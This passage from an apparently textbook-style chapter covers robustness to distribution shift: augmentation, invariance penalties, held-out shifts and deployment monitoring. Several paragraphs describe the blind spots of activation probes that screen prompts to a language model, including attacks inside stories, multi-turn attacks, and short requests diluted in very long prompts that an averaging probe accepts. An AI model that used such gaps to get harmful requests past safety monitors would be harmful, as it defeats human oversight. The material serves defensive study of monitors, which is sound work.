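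Training on long prompts worked slightly better still. Kramár and colleagues made these prompts by placing a short request before, after or between large pieces of program code, which left the label unchanged. But the activations for these prompts did not fit in their processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. Changing the probe's design and training only on short prompts worked nearly as well. If a builder knows exactly how a shift causes errors, redesigning the model may be cheaper than simulating the shift.

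The remedy helped only with length. The new design missed about as many attacks in stories as the original attention probe and still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The long test prompts were also artificial, with each request in one piece. A request scattered across a long prompt might be harder to catch with ten-token averages.

### Why a shift may be missing from the set

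The simplest reason a shift falls outside the chosen set is that nobody thought of it. A team that expects a noisier camera may train on noise and never consider coloured fringes from the lens. Training with Patch Gaussian made a network worse on images with these fringes. No technique can list such shifts in advance, so the team has to rely on general robustness and on noticing problems early.

Other shifts can be identified but not simulated. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides. A program can imitate another hospital's staining, but not its patients' ages and other illnesses, which may affect how their tissue looks. The dataset does not record these facts, and no known formula turns an image of a 50-year-old's tissue into one of an 80-year-old's. Similarly, redshifting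 cannot produce a type of supernova that has no labelled examples.

If the ages were recorded and the training set included some older patients, the builder could give their slides more weight. Otherwise someone has to collect slides from older patients.

Carvalho and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages a network from using anything that differs between hospitals. Their task is anomaly detection, in which a model sees only healthy tissue during training and must notice tumours later. The penalty compares the embeddings $Z$ of healthy tissue from each pair of training hospitals $e$ and $e'$:

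$$\Omega=\sum_{e\neq e'}\text{MMD}\big(p(Z\,|\,\text{healthy},e),\;p(Z\,|\,\text{healthy},e')\big),$$

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy. With three training hospitals, it improved all six detection methods they tested on both unseen hospitals, by 0.1 to 11 points of AUC.

This penalty doesn't require simulating the patients, but it can only suppress differences that already exist among the training hospitals. If all three treat mainly older patients, it won't protect the model when a hospital with young patients starts using it. Like domain-invariant augmentation, the penalty may also remove useful information if one hospital's tissue looks different for medical reasons.

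Augmentation also can't prepare a model for concept shift, such as when taxonomists split one species of fox into two. Preparing the model better for other shifts can even lower its accuracy under concept shift. In a two-class task, a model that follows the old rule 95% of the time will be right on 5% of the inputs whose labels have reversed. If training raises the first figure to 98%, the second falls to 2%.

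Finally, a model that can handle several changes separately may fail when they occur together. At night, a camera trap may switch to infrared, produce more noise and blur moving animals in the same photograph. If a program applies each of these effects independently to 10% of its training copies, all three appear together in only one copy in a thousand. Even when Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on many distortions, they applied only one to each image. A builder who knows that some changes tend to coincide should apply them together more often.

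Carvalho and colleagues trained five detection methods to recognise one kind of clothing, then altered the hue, texture, lightness and position of the test images, adding one change at a time. Without the penalty, the average AUC fell from 73% to 64% after the first change, then to 62%, 59% and 57%, where 50% is guessing. They always added the changes in the same order, so it is unclear whether four changes together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. The penalty is also difficult to extend to many kinds of change at once, because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly.

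### Broad mixtures and their cost

A common response to unknown shifts is to train on many different transformations. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, without the drop on fog that noise training caused. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) similarly reports that mixtures covering low, middle and high frequencies, particularly AugMix, improve overall robustness.

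Broad methods also kept more of their benefit on the new ImageNet corruptions. AutoAugment kept about 65% of its improvement over standard augmentation and AugMix about 60%, compared with 41% for ANT and 13% for Patch Gaussian, both of which add only noise. Breadth is fairly easy to achieve in these experiments because only a small share of the training images has to resemble a given corruption. However, AutoAugment's improvement was small on both benchmarks, so breadth alone does not guarantee much robustness.

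If breadth does lower performance on the expected inputs, the choice depends on how many inputs will be unexpected. Take an invented case in which a narrow set of augmentations gives 90% accuracy on foreseen inputs and 50% on unforeseen ones, while a broad set gives 86% and 65%. If a share $u$ of inputs is unforeseen, the overall accuracies are

$$90-40u\quad\text{and}\quad 86-21u.$$

The narrow and broad sets score the same at $u=4/19$, or about 21% unforeseen inputs. At 10%, the narrow set scores higher, 86.0% to 83.9%. At 30%, the broad set scores higher, 79.7% to 78.0%.

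If broader augmentation lowers accuracy by $c$ points on foreseen inputs and raises it by $g$ points on unforeseen ones, it is worthwhile once the share $u$ of unforeseen inputs exceeds $c/(c+g)$. This assumes that all errors are equally bad, but errors on unforeseen inputs may do more damage. For example, an unusual scan may come from an unusually ill patient. If these errors do five times as much damage, then with $c=4$ and $g=15$ the threshold becomes $4/(4+5\times15)$, or about 5%. The share $u$ is hard to know before deployment. Accuracy on unforeseen inputs, with or without broader augmentation, is also an estimate, and it depends on which shifts the builder used to represent the unforeseen.

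### Rejecting extreme transformations

Wider ranges of transformation produce more variety but also more images that nobody could label. Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, try to keep the variety and discard the ruined images. For each training image, their program makes a mild version with a flip, a crop and a slight change of colour, and a strong version that adds a further edit, drawn from ranges wider than usual. It then trains on whichever has the higher score

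$$R=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{current}}-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{average}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{current}}$ is the current classifier's loss, and $\ell_{\text{average}}$ is the loss of a steadier copy whose parameters are a moving average over past training steps. An image scores well if its loss is high under the current classifier but low under the steadier copy.

Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and the mild version has losses of 0.3 and 0.2, for a score of 0.05. A strong version with losses of 2.0 and 1.2 scores 0.40, so the program uses it. A nearly black version with losses of 2.5 and 2.6 scores $-0.05$, so the program falls back on the mild one.

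They tested this on five collections of images, training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Augmentation | New data from the training domains | Domain left out |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| Wider ranges | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| Wider ranges with rejection | 84.5 | 65.2 |

Going from wide to wider ranges loses 0.4 points on familiar domains and gains 0.3 on new ones, so by the break-even formula it would help overall only if more than 57% of inputs came from new domains. With rejection, the loss disappears. These differences are too small for averages of three runs to establish firmly. Another version reached 67.0% on the domain left out, but it also used the moving-average copy as the final classifier. Such averaged models are often more robust even without rejection, so the result can't be attributed to rejection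 alone.

Rejection also adds no new kinds of transformation, because it only controls how strongly to apply edits that somebody has already listed. Like DoGE's filter, it can discard a useful image because the model does not recognise it yet. For example, the program may treat a realistic imitation of a dark forest as a ruined photograph.

### Leaving a shift out on purpose

Besides holding out a training camera, a builder can hold out a known shift to estimate how a model will handle unforeseen ones. Mintun and colleagues compare this to splitting data into training, validation and test sets, but the builder splits transformations instead. The builder uses one group of transformations to train the model, a second to choose between candidate methods, and a third only for the final test.

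The training and test groups have to be dissimilar. If a team trains on noise in patches and tests on noise across the whole image, it will learn little about how the model handles blur. ImageNet-C comes with a few extra corruptions for validation, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main ones. It is safer to hold out a whole family, such as every kind of blur. For real domains, the equivalent is to hold out every camera of one model or every hospital in one country, rather than a random few.

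Kramár and colleagues tested on long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks in stories. None of these appeared in the training or validation data, so they could not influence the choice of threshold. Without the long prompts, the attention probe would have looked about as good as the new design.

Such tests give only a rough forecast because the number of shifts is small. Suppose a team leaves out each of four shifts in turn and measures accuracies of 70%, 62%, 45% and 63%. The average is 60%, but the standard deviation is 11 points, so a fifth shift could easily bring accuracy down to 45% or lower. Testing on more photographs of the same four shifts would not narrow this range. The four shifts are also not a random sample of future shifts, since the team thought of all of them, and shifts nobody has thought of may be worse.

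After the test, the team can add the left-out shifts back to the training set and train a final model on all the shifts. The measured accuracy then describes the method rather than the final model. The final model should do better on the shifts that were left out, but none remain unseen to test it on.

### Monitoring in use

No set of transformations covers every shift, so the builder also needs to notice when the data have changed. One way is to run a statistical test for shift on recent inputs, like those Rabanser and colleagues compared. Such a test needs no labels and can raise an alarm within days, but an alarm does not show that the model is making more errors. For example, a camera that starts adding a date stamp to the corner of its images produces a consistent difference that may not matter. The test can also miss a harmful change, and it cannot detect a new labelling rule if the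 inputs look the same as before.

A monitor that flags unusual inputs is itself a model, and a shift can mislead it. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an anomaly detector may treat every healthy sample from a new environment as abnormal. If a hospital changes its stain, the monitor could flag every slide for review, and staff might soon ignore the warnings.

Labelling a random sample of recent inputs measures the errors directly. Suppose a model was 90% accurate at launch, and each month a biologist labels 100 randomly chosen recent photographs. The team investigates whenever the model got fewer than 84 right. If accuracy is still 90%, this happens by chance in about 2% of months. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the first monthly check has about an 80% chance of detecting it. A fall to 87% could go unnoticed for a long time, and so could a complete failure on one rare species.

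The team can prevent some errors while it investigates. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. Prompts with very low scores are accepted, those with very high scores are flagged, and the rest go to a language model, which is slower but handles unfamiliar inputs better. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the comparison was very uncertain. It also cost roughly a fiftieth as much as sending everything to the language model.

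This works only when the first classifier is uncertain about the inputs it gets wrong. In the example with 20 harmful tokens, the averaging probe gives a prompt of 900,000 tokens a score close to that of a harmless prompt. If the lower threshold is above that score, the system accepts the attack without sending it to the language model. A random sample can still catch such errors, but if one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, a reviewer would have to check 100,000 prompts on average to find one.
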